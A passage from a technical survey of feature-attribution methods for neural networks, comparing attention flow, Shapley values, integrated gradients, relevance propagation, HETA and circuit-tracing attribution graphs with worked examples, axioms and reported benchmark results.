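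Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. An algorithm can still route each flow in several ways, but the flow's size is unique, and tokens don't compete for capacity. The scores are then Shapley values, though Metzger and colleagues call this result trivial because the payoff is a sum of independent numbers. Abnar and Zuidema had already computed the same scores in 2020, so only the payoff is new.

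Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep a joint flow but change the problem so that it has only one solution. For edges with flow f and capacity u, they maximise

total flow + μ × the sum over edges of [ log f + log(u − f) ]

where μ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, which pushes the solution away from both extremes and makes it unique. They then prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. However, their proof again computes the flow once and adds up the outflows of a coalition's members, so it is as trivial as the proof for separate flows.

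A more informative payoff would recompute the joint maximum flow for each coalition. Its Shapley values would account for competition, but there would be too many coalitions to calculate the values exactly for all but short prompts. This would remove the main practical advantage Ethayarajh and Jurafsky saw in attention flow, which was a Shapley value they could compute exactly in reasonable time.

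### Flows on the worked network

We can compare all these versions on the small worked network (h1 = a + b, h2 = a, h3 = c and y = 2·h1 − 2·h2 + h3). To imitate attention weights, we divide the absolute value of each term entering a node by the sum of those absolute values. The edges into h1 from a and b then each have capacity 1/2. The edges into y have capacity 4/7 from h1, 2/7 from h2 and 1/7 from h3. The edges into h2 and h3 have capacity 1.

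When each input uses the network alone, a can send 1/2 through h1 and 2/7 through h2, or about 0.79 in total, b can send 1/2, and c can send 1/7. These separate flows sum to about 1.43, but the edges into y can carry only 1 in total.

In a joint maximum flow, h1 must deliver 4/7, and inputs a and b can each supply up to 1/2. Input a can therefore supply between 1/14 and 1/2 through h1, in addition to the 2/7 it sends through h2. A correct algorithm could return a maximum flow that assigns 0.36 to a and 0.50 to b, or one that assigns 0.79 to a and 0.07 to b, so an auditor could see either input ranked first.

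For the game that recomputes the joint flow, c always adds 1/7. The contributions of a and b depend on which joins first:

| Order | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a before b | 11/14 | 1/14 |
| b before a | 5/14 | 1/2 |
| Average | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The complete results are:

| Score | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flows | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.43 |
| Joint flow, possible range | 0.36–0.79 | 0.07–0.50 | 0.14 | 1 |
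| Shapley value of the joint-flow game | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1 |
| True effect of setting the input to 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | – |

The Shapley values of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 equal the backward PageRank scores computed from the size of each activation times its coefficient. They match because a and b contribute equally to h1. The two methods usually differ when contributions are unequal. For example, if h1 received 0.6 from a and 0.4 from b but could pass on only 0.8, the Shapley values for that part of the network would be 0.5 and 0.3, while PageRank would assign 0.48 and 0.32.

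The joint-flow game satisfies all four axioms, yet input a still ranks first, even though adding it to the network's input never changes y. The axioms allow this because a is not a null player in this game. The capacities have no signs, so the two paths from a cannot cancel, and adding a to any coalition increases the flow. Satisfying the axioms for flow through the graph therefore guarantees nothing about the model's output.

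The null player axiom would rarely apply to a real transformer anyway. The attention weights that the mask allows are never exactly zero, so every token with a route to the output has some flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model must already have extracted all the useful information from it, but this would rarely happen for the same reason.

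Metzger and colleagues report a case where a trained model's flow scores did not match its behaviour. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer" with and without a smiling emoji at the end. Adding the emoji raised the probability of a positive label from 0.008 to 0.585. Yet "killer" had the highest flow of any ordinary token in both versions, and the emoji's flow was low, so an auditor who relied on the flow scores would have overlooked the token that changed the label.

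The scores were more helpful in another test, where a model had to find values that make the formula "b or (a and not a)" true. Whether the formula is true depends only on b, and the tokens for a had much less flow than the token for b, even with the two parts in reverse order.

### Changing the capacities

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also changed the capacities, which in plain attention flow are the attention weights. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and set negative results to zero. Unlike plain attention flow, this version depends on the chosen output.

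They compared the methods on text classifiers by masking the highest-scoring tokens, from 10% to 90% of the text, and averaging the drop in the predicted label's probability. A larger drop suggests that the method found tokens the model relied on. Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, later applied PageRank to similar graphs. They did not include a flow method in their comparison, but the two papers report identical figures for the baselines they share, so we can put the results side by side:

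| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| PageRank, attention weights | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| Flow, weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
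| PageRank, weights × gradients | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |

Plain attention flow beat rollout on four of the five datasets but lost to integrated gradients on all five. Flow and PageRank were nearly tied on three datasets when both used attention weights, and adding gradients improved both methods on every dataset. The choice of edge weights seems to matter more than the choice between these two algorithms, except on the IMDB film reviews, where flow with gradients was far ahead. None of these classifiers has a causal mask, and Azarkhalili and colleagues say that their PageRank method does not yet work for models that have one.

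Gradients don't solve cancellation, because the method discards negative values. If we treat the coefficients of the worked network as its attention weights, the new capacities are 2 for each edge into h1, 4 from h1 to y, and 1 for each edge on the path from c. Both edges on the path through h2 have a value of −2, so their capacities become zero. The flows from a, b and c are 2, 2 and 1. The scores of b and c match their true effects, but a ties with b because the method, like the proximity rule, removes the cancelling path.

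Some newer methods use the word "flow" without computing a maximum flow. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, score the tokens of a model's reasoning to decide which should count most in training. They multiply weights along paths, keep only the paths that reach the answer, and rescale each token's outgoing weights to sum to 1. On school mathematics problems, they blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, generate its answer again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the highest-scoring tokens, 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-scoring ones. This is good evidence that the scores identify tokens that affect the answer, but it doesn't support maximum flow, because the scores add up path strengths as rollout does.

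## Gradient attributions and their axioms

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Gradients can be positive or negative, so they can show one path cancelling another, which attention rollout and attention flow cannot do because attention weights are never negative. Unlike a rollout score, a gradient also depends on the target.

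### The gradient as a sum over paths

The chain rule from calculus connects the gradient to the graph. If the output y depends directly on the nodes h₁ to hₘ, then for any input x

dy/dx = sum over k of (∂y/∂hₖ) × (dhₖ/dx)

Each factor dhₖ/dx may run through earlier nodes, so we can expand it in the same way and continue until only local derivatives remain. Every path from x to y then supplies exactly one term:

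dy/dx = sum over all paths from x to y of the product of the local derivatives along the path

This is Katz centrality without decay and with negative edges allowed. In the worked network (h1 = a + b, h2 = a, h3 = c and y = 2·h1 − 2·h2 + h3), the gradients with respect to a, b and c are therefore 0, 2 and 1, which match the signed Katz scores and the true effects.

Analysts often multiply each gradient by its input's value to get a score called gradient times input. In any linear network, this score is exactly the effect of setting the input to 0. Here all three inputs equal 1, so the scores equal the gradients.

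Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, sums over all the paths without listing them. It works backwards from the output and visits each edge once, but it returns only the total. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) points out that this total does not reveal whether a few paths dominate, and generalises the algorithm so that it can, for instance, take a maximum where the ordinary version adds. For input a, the total is 0 but the strongest path has strength 2, so an auditor who sees both numbers can tell that the paths cancel and that the connection is not missing.

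The gradient does not depend on how the analyst draws the graph. If we simplify the example network to y = 2b + c, the gradients are still 0, 2 and 1, although the unsigned Katz scores change. But gradients describe the network only at the current input, so they can miss influences that matter.

### When the gradient is zero

The function y = min(1, u + v) at u = v = 1 resembles the earlier prompt with two sentences, either of which was enough to produce a harmful answer. The sum u + v is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so small changes to u or v don't affect y and both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 also leaves y at 1, because the other input alone brings the sum to 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0.

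As in the two-sentence example, the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Integrated gradients also gives each 1/2, by averaging the gradient over a range of inputs. If u and v rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate, their sum reaches the cap halfway. Both gradients are 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so each averages 1/2.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

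IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

In practice, a program samples the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). If the program samples the example above at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest. Each input then scores 0.4. The scores sum to 0.8 instead of 1, so the analyst needs more points.

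In a language model, the inputs to this formula are the numbers in each token's vector. Adding up the scores within each vector gives one score per token without changing the total.

### Axioms about the function

Sundararajan and colleagues say that they turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. They use these axioms:

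- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Dummy: if the output never depends on an input, that input scores zero. (Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a second part of sensitivity.)
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for αF + βG are α times the scores for F plus β times the scores for G.
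- Completeness: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have the same value and the same baseline value, they get the same score.

These axioms concern the function that the network computes, not its nodes or edges, so dummy is the behavioural axiom that Katz centrality without signs violated when it ranked a first. Integrated gradients satisfies all six. Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the products (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ sum to the rate at which F changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives F(x) − F(x′). Plain gradients fail sensitivity. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0.

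The axioms still leave room for disagreement, as the scores for u and v in three small functions show:

| Function and input | Gradient × input | Effect of removing each alone | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, u + v) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(u, v) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| u² × v at (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

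In the second row, v is larger than u all along the line from zero, so small changes in v never affect the output there and integrated gradients gives v no credit. But removing v would lower the output from 1 to 0. The zero score doesn't violate Dummy, which requires a zero score for any input that never affects the output but also allows one for an input that does. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example and call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

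Suppose a model complies only when a prompt contains both a harmful request and a claim of authority. If its response behaves like min(u, v), where u and v are the strengths of these two features, integrated gradients can attribute the whole response to just one of them, which could matter to an auditor.

The second row also shows how unstable the scores can be. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to u, and at (1.01, 1) all of it goes to v. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that the scores can jump like this in networks with ReLU or maximum functions. It also bounds how fast the scores change if the model's gradient itself changes smoothly.

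### What uniqueness requires

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that integrated gradients has a special status, but both steps have gaps. They first claimed that only path methods, which add up the gradient's contributions along some path from baseline to input, satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that preserves symmetry.

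The first step relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project. The theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share, and it covers only monotone paths, on which no input backtracks. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attribution scores must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim fails when negative scores are allowed.

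For example, let F = u × v, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1/2, 1). Suppose a path raises u to 1, raises v to 1, and then lowers u to 1/2. The second step gives v a score of 1, and the third gives u a score of −1/2. The total is 1/2, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But u gets a negative score even though raising u never lowers F.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output, no input may get a negative score. Only monotone path methods and averages of them then remain. The Shapley value is one such average, taken over the n! paths that switch the inputs on one at a time.

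The second step fails because symmetry applies only when two inputs have equal values. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path method can follow the straight line in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap with three more axioms, each of which appears in at least one of their theorems:

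- Affine scale invariance: changing an input's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores.
- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs' values.
- Symmetric monotonicity: if the derivative of G with respect to input j is everywhere at least as large as the derivative of F with respect to input i, then j's score in G, per unit of change from the baseline, is at least as large as i's in F.

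Each row below is enough to leave integrated gradients as the only method:

| Methods under consideration | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |

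The theorem in the third row applies to smooth functions. For ReLU networks, it also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that applies where derivatives do not exist. A fourth theorem, also for smooth functions, assumes a rule for dividing credit in products of powers. For u¹⁰⁰ × v with a zero baseline, u must get 100/101 of the credit and v 1/101, because u appears 100 times in the product and v once.

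An auditor relying on uniqueness therefore has to accept one of the less familiar axioms. Proportionality is easy to question because it gives u a score of 1/4 and v a score of 3/4 for min(1, u + v) at (1, 3), although either input alone would produce the full output. Someone who thinks two sufficient causes deserve equal credit should prefer the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality makes more sense for sharing costs, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

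### Scores for internal units

Integrated gradients can also score a neuron or another component inside the model. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) does this with conductance, which counts only the part of an input's influence that passes through a particular neuron h:

conductance of h for input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of (∂F/∂h × ∂h/∂xᵢ) along the line

In the worked network, with a baseline of zero, the conductances are:

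| Node | From a | From b | From c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| h2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The bottom row contains the integrated gradients of the inputs, and the right-hand column divides the same total among the internal nodes. The table also shows the two opposing routes from a, which are not visible in a's score.

Calculating every entry separately is slow in a large network. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that a neuron's total conductance is a path method. The path consists of the values that the layer's neurons take as the input moves from its baseline to its actual value. Following this path directly takes about as long as computing ordinary integrated gradients. The neurons' values can rise and then fall along the way, so the path need not be monotone, and the uniqueness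 theorems for monotone paths do not cover conductance.

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposes a different measure, internal influence, which averages ∂y/∂h over the inputs the analyst chooses to study. It is the only measure that satisfies the following three axioms. In a linear system, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. The measure must depend only on the model's behavior on the chosen inputs, and it must weight those inputs by how often they occur.

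Internal influence gives h1 a score of 2, its coefficient, while conductance gives it 4. The earlier rescaling, which halves h1 and doubles its outgoing weight, leaves its conductance at 4 but doubles its internal influence to 4. Conductance is therefore safer for comparing neurons. Internal influence is suited to estimating how the output would respond to a slight change in a neuron.

Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance on the image classifier ResNet-152 by setting neurons to zero in order of their average score. In a convolutional layer, zeroing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed the model's accuracy, while zeroing the lowest-scoring first preserved it better than a random order did. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

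They also used a photograph of two traffic lights and removed the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the scores around the right-hand light. The model's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the scores moved to the left-hand light. An auditor should expect something similar when a prompt contains two reasons for the same answer, because disabling the components behind one may leave the model using the other.

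### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's value and divides it among the nodes of each earlier layer in turn. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states the conservation principle behind LRP, which is that the nodes' shares in every layer sum to the logit being explained.

At a node that adds up weighted inputs, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. In the worked network, y is 3 and the contributions of h1, h2 and h3 are 4, −2 and 1, so these are their shares. The 4 at h1 divides equally between a and b, the −2 at h2 goes to a, and the 1 at h3 goes to c. Inputs a, b and c end with 0, 2 and 1. This is backward PageRank with activation times coefficient as the edge weight, except that it keeps the signs and starts with 3 at the output. (Programs add a small number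 ε to the denominator so that they never divide by zero.)

For activation functions, LRP uses a different rule, the identity rule, which passes the share arriving at the function's output unchanged to its input. For y = min(1, u + v) at u = v = 1, the whole output of 1 passes back to the sum, which divides it equally, so u and v get 1/2 each. LRP avoids the zero gradient in this example without averaging over many inputs.

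But LRP's result depends on how the network computes the function. We can also write min(1, u + v) as 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v). At u = v = 1 the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant 1 receives all the credit and both inputs score 0. The two networks always give the same output, yet LRP explains them differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give another pair of equivalent networks with the same problem. An auditor who uses LRP therefore learns about a particular implementation, and a developer could change the explanation without changing any of the network's outputs.

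Early versions for transformers applied the LRP rules only inside attention and did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs. Achtibat and colleagues published a more complete version, AttnLRP, in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of it that looks like gradient times input:

relevance = input × modified gradient

The calculation takes one backward pass, with changed local derivatives at activation functions, attention and normalisation. For an activation function g with input z, the identity rule amounts to replacing the derivative g′(z) with g(z)/z. In the example above, z is 2 and g(z) is 1, so the ratio 1/2 replaces the derivative of 0. The result is still a sum over paths, with ratios in place of some derivatives. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that methods for transformers should also attribute relevance to token positions, which earlier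 versions left out.

### HETA and its comparison with older methods

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine several kinds of evidence in one score for models that generate text:

score of token i = Mᵢ × (½Sᵢ + ½Kᵢ)

- M is a version of attention rollout that also takes account of the size of the vectors that attention moves.
- S measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's vector changes. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.
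- K measures how far the probabilities of the next token move when the method masks token i.

All three parts are non-negative, so the score cannot show whether a token supported or opposed the output.

Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods on three benchmarks. One of them, LongRA, tests whether a model can connect related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" across distracting sentences. The metric Soft-NC perturbs tokens more heavily the higher their scores are and measures how much the output changes, so higher values are better. The LongRA results include:

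| Method | GPT-J 6B | Phi-3 14B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.41 | 0.39 | −1.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| ReAgent | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

ReAgent, an earlier method, needs no access to the model's internals. On a companion metric, which measures how well keeping the high-scoring tokens preserves the output, HETA scored 2.31 to 2.60 and no other method exceeded 0.58.

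The margin is very large, but there are reasons for caution. HETA masks each token as part of its calculation, which gives it an advantage on a test that also perturbs tokens. For Llama, rollout scored −1.48 and integrated gradients 0.13 on all three benchmarks, which is surprising for three different datasets. The comparison also included no form of LRP, so it does not show whether HETA improves on AttnLRP.

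Pramanik and colleagues also tested the methods on 2,000 texts, each combining an irrelevant story, a scientific passage containing an answer, and a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled the relevant words. The metric is the attribution on the relevant words of the scientific passage minus the attribution on the story. For Llama, rollout scored −0.39, integrated gradients −0.28 and HETA 5.10. But the definition first scales the attributions to sum to 1, so no score should exceed 1. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the scores are weak evidence even for the ranking of the methods.

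The case for the curvature term also has a gap, because the curvature is 0 in the example Pramanik and colleagues use to motivate it, the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0). Both gradients are 0 there, and integrated gradients from (−1, −1) also gives 0, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output. In the example min(1, u + v), the curvature is also 0 and masking either input alone changes nothing, so HETA would score both inputs at 0. A real transformer is rarely exactly flat, so curvature may still help in practice, but HETA has no axiom that guarantees credit for two inputs that can replace each other.

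### Questions that complete scores cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods satisfying completeness and a form of linearity can be useless for predicting what happens when an input changes. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods.

The idea is visible with a single input x, a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the score at F(1) − F(0). Consider three functions:

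| Function | Score | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F(x) = x | 1 | 1 |
| G(x) = 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| H(x) = 1 − x up to x = ½, then x | 0 | 1 |

F and G have the same score, but a small increase in x raises F and lowers G. Near x = 1, H is identical to F, yet H's score is zero. The score alone therefore does not determine whether a small change in x would move the output, or in which direction.

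Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a theorem about telling apart two kinds of behaviour near an input. A user sees the attribution score and guesses which kind the model has. Take the probability of guessing correctly for the worst-case model of each kind. The theorem says that these two probabilities sum to at most 1, which is what a coin flip achieves. It has two main conditions:

- The question concerns a range of values around the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
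- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

For small enough changes in the input, the plain gradient can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to the input, while complete and linear methods cannot. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

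A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could be used to infer if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. The networks were small, and none were language models.

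People do make the unreliable inferences that the theorem describes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

A defender of integrated gradients can argue that the score for G is correct, because moving x from 0 to 1 raised G by 1 and completeness does not guarantee anything about the slope. If the auditor wants to know the effect of replacing the input with the baseline value, the first condition fails and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not directly cover Shapley values for tokens that are either present or absent, because it requires inputs that can take more than a few values.

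This defence works when there is only one input. With several, an input's score can still differ from the effect of removing it, as in min(u, v) and min(1, u + v). A complete method divides the combined effect of changing all the inputs among them, so an auditor who wants to know the effect of removing one input has to measure it directly.

Practical results also support using integrated gradients. The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues notice that a chemistry model gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in its architecture. They also found that a question classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In both cases they used the scores as clues and then investigated, which the theorem does not rule out.

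Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the auditor wants to detect a 1% change in output when one feature varies by up to 5%. By their formula, each random query has a 40% chance of exposing the change, so five queries detect it with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If ten features vary together, the auditor needs roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

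### Inputs that vary together

A more recent objection concerns strongly correlated inputs, such as successive values in many time series. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) sets out two conditions for a good score. Models that agree on all realistic data should get the same scores, and an input should score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known.

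One example uses data in which the later value x₂ is always δ times the earlier value x₁. The first model computes β·x₂, and the second computes β·x₂ + γ(x₂ − δ·x₁). The extra term is zero on this data, so the two models agree on realistic inputs, but the second has a gradient of −γδ with respect to x₁. Integrated gradients gave x₁ a score of 0.00 in the first model and 0.20 in the second. KernelSHAP, an estimator of Shapley values, gave the same scores.

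Three methods that replace removed values with more realistic ones avoided this error. But in a model that did use x₁, two of them gave it a score of zero and the third gave it only 0.01. The paper's abstract attributes such failures to how existing methods compute scores, while a later section attributes them to using a single number for each input. The examples support only the first explanation, since a single number per input could give the right answer for x₁ in all these models.

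x₂ also adds no information once x₁ is known, because x₁ determines x₂. The second condition therefore requires both inputs to score zero, even in the first model, which uses only x₂. No method can satisfy both this condition and completeness.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result about correlated inputs. If equally good models can differ in which of two correlated inputs they rely on more, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair. This matters to a scientist who wants to know which variables are important in general, but an auditor investigating one deployed model loses little by giving up stability across models.

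The requirement to ignore unrealistic inputs is harder for an auditor to accept. The two time-series models above agree on ordinary data but respond differently to values that break the usual pattern, and integrated gradients can detect that difference. A jailbreak prompt may also break the usual pattern of a model's inputs.

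## Summing paths in attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit tracing also adds up paths, but most nodes in its graphs represent features, which researchers can often label with a concept. The method draws an attribution graph for one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the tokens and the candidate outputs, and the edges are direct linear effects. Each node's influence score is the total strength of its paths to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The scores predict fairly well what happens when researchers ablate a feature. But they omit the sign of every edge, so an input with no effect on the output can still rank first.

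### From a model to a graph

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes paths through neurons hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. Each of its features reads the vector at a position in one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token on average.

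The substitute is imperfect. When it takes over from the MLPs completely, the resulting model agrees with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts (a set that leaves out easy predictions). To describe one prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model:

1. Replace the output of each MLP with the sum of what the active features contribute.
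2. Add an error term at each layer and position, equal to whatever the features fail to reproduce on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale vectors, at their values on this prompt.

The local model's output on the prompt now matches the original's exactly. Between one feature and the next, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so each direct effect has a definite size:

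edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight of the edge from node s to node t covers every route between them through residual connections and frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear in the graph as longer paths. A feature's total input, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edge weights. Error terms also have nodes, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

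### From edges to influence scores

The influence score takes four more steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight. (Ameisen and colleagues also allow setting negative weights to zero.)
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
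4. Average the rows of B that belong to the output tokens, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens.

A² contains the strengths of the two-edge paths, A³ those of the three-edge paths, and so on. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A leaves only I, which is why a single matrix inverse gives the whole sum. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix multiplies B by the output weights from the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero.)

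The division in step 2 prevents double counting. In the worked network (h1 = a + b, h2 = a, h3 = c and y = 2·h1 − 2·h2 + h3, with all inputs equal to 1), the edge from b to h1 has weight 1 and the edge from h1 to y has weight 2 × 2 = 4. Their product is 4, but b contributes only 2 to y through h1, because half of h1's activation comes from a. Dividing the first weight by the total input to h1, which is 2, gives the correct contribution, ½ × 4 = 2.

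The edges into y have weights 4, −2 and 1. After steps 1 and 2 they become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which are the scores of h1, h2 and h3. The two-edge paths then give the scores of the inputs:

- a: ½ × 4/7 + 1 × 2/7 = 4/7
- b: ½ × 4/7 = 2/7
- c: 1 × 1/7 = 1/7

These scores are computed in the same way as the earlier backward PageRank scores, except that each output token starts with its weight from step 4. A node's score is the probability that a random walk from the output back towards the prompt passes through it. Such a walk can end only at a token or an error node, so the scores of those nodes sum to 1.

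Ameisen and colleagues use the scores mainly to prune graphs that can have millions of edges. They keep the highest-scoring nodes that together make up about 80% of the total score. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

### Checking the scores against ablations

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They compared three ways of predicting the change: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence score. The influence score predicted the change best and the direct edge came second, so the longer paths add information.

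They also tested influence between pairs of features. For each pair, they ablated the earlier feature and compared the size of the resulting change in the later one with the influence in the graph. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72.

This test was easier to pass than it may appear. Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights in their perturbation experiments, so they could not detect effects that work by changing attention. They also point out that the experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges, because an ablation removes the same linear term that the edge measures. The experiments are therefore a real test only of whether the graph predicts the knock-on effects.

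Those predictions get less accurate over more layers. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The changes differed more with each layer after that, and more in size than in direction. They suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause this, since the original model recomputes these after a disturbance.

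Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran a pairwise test that let attention change. They studied models that generate images from text, using one transcoder per layer for the image and another for the text. Their influence matrix is the same, but the target is the input to one chosen feature and not an output token. In each graph they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each one in the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29:

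| Model | Type of target feature | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Image | 51 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Text | 35 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | Image | 80 | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium | Image | 80 | 0.58 |

These results are only a little lower than 0.72, which is encouraging given the harder test. However, the FLUX.1[schnell] graphs came from the paper's case studies rather than a random sample, and their individual correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Pairs with similar low or medium predicted influence could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The scores are therefore better at finding the strongest influences than at ranking the rest.

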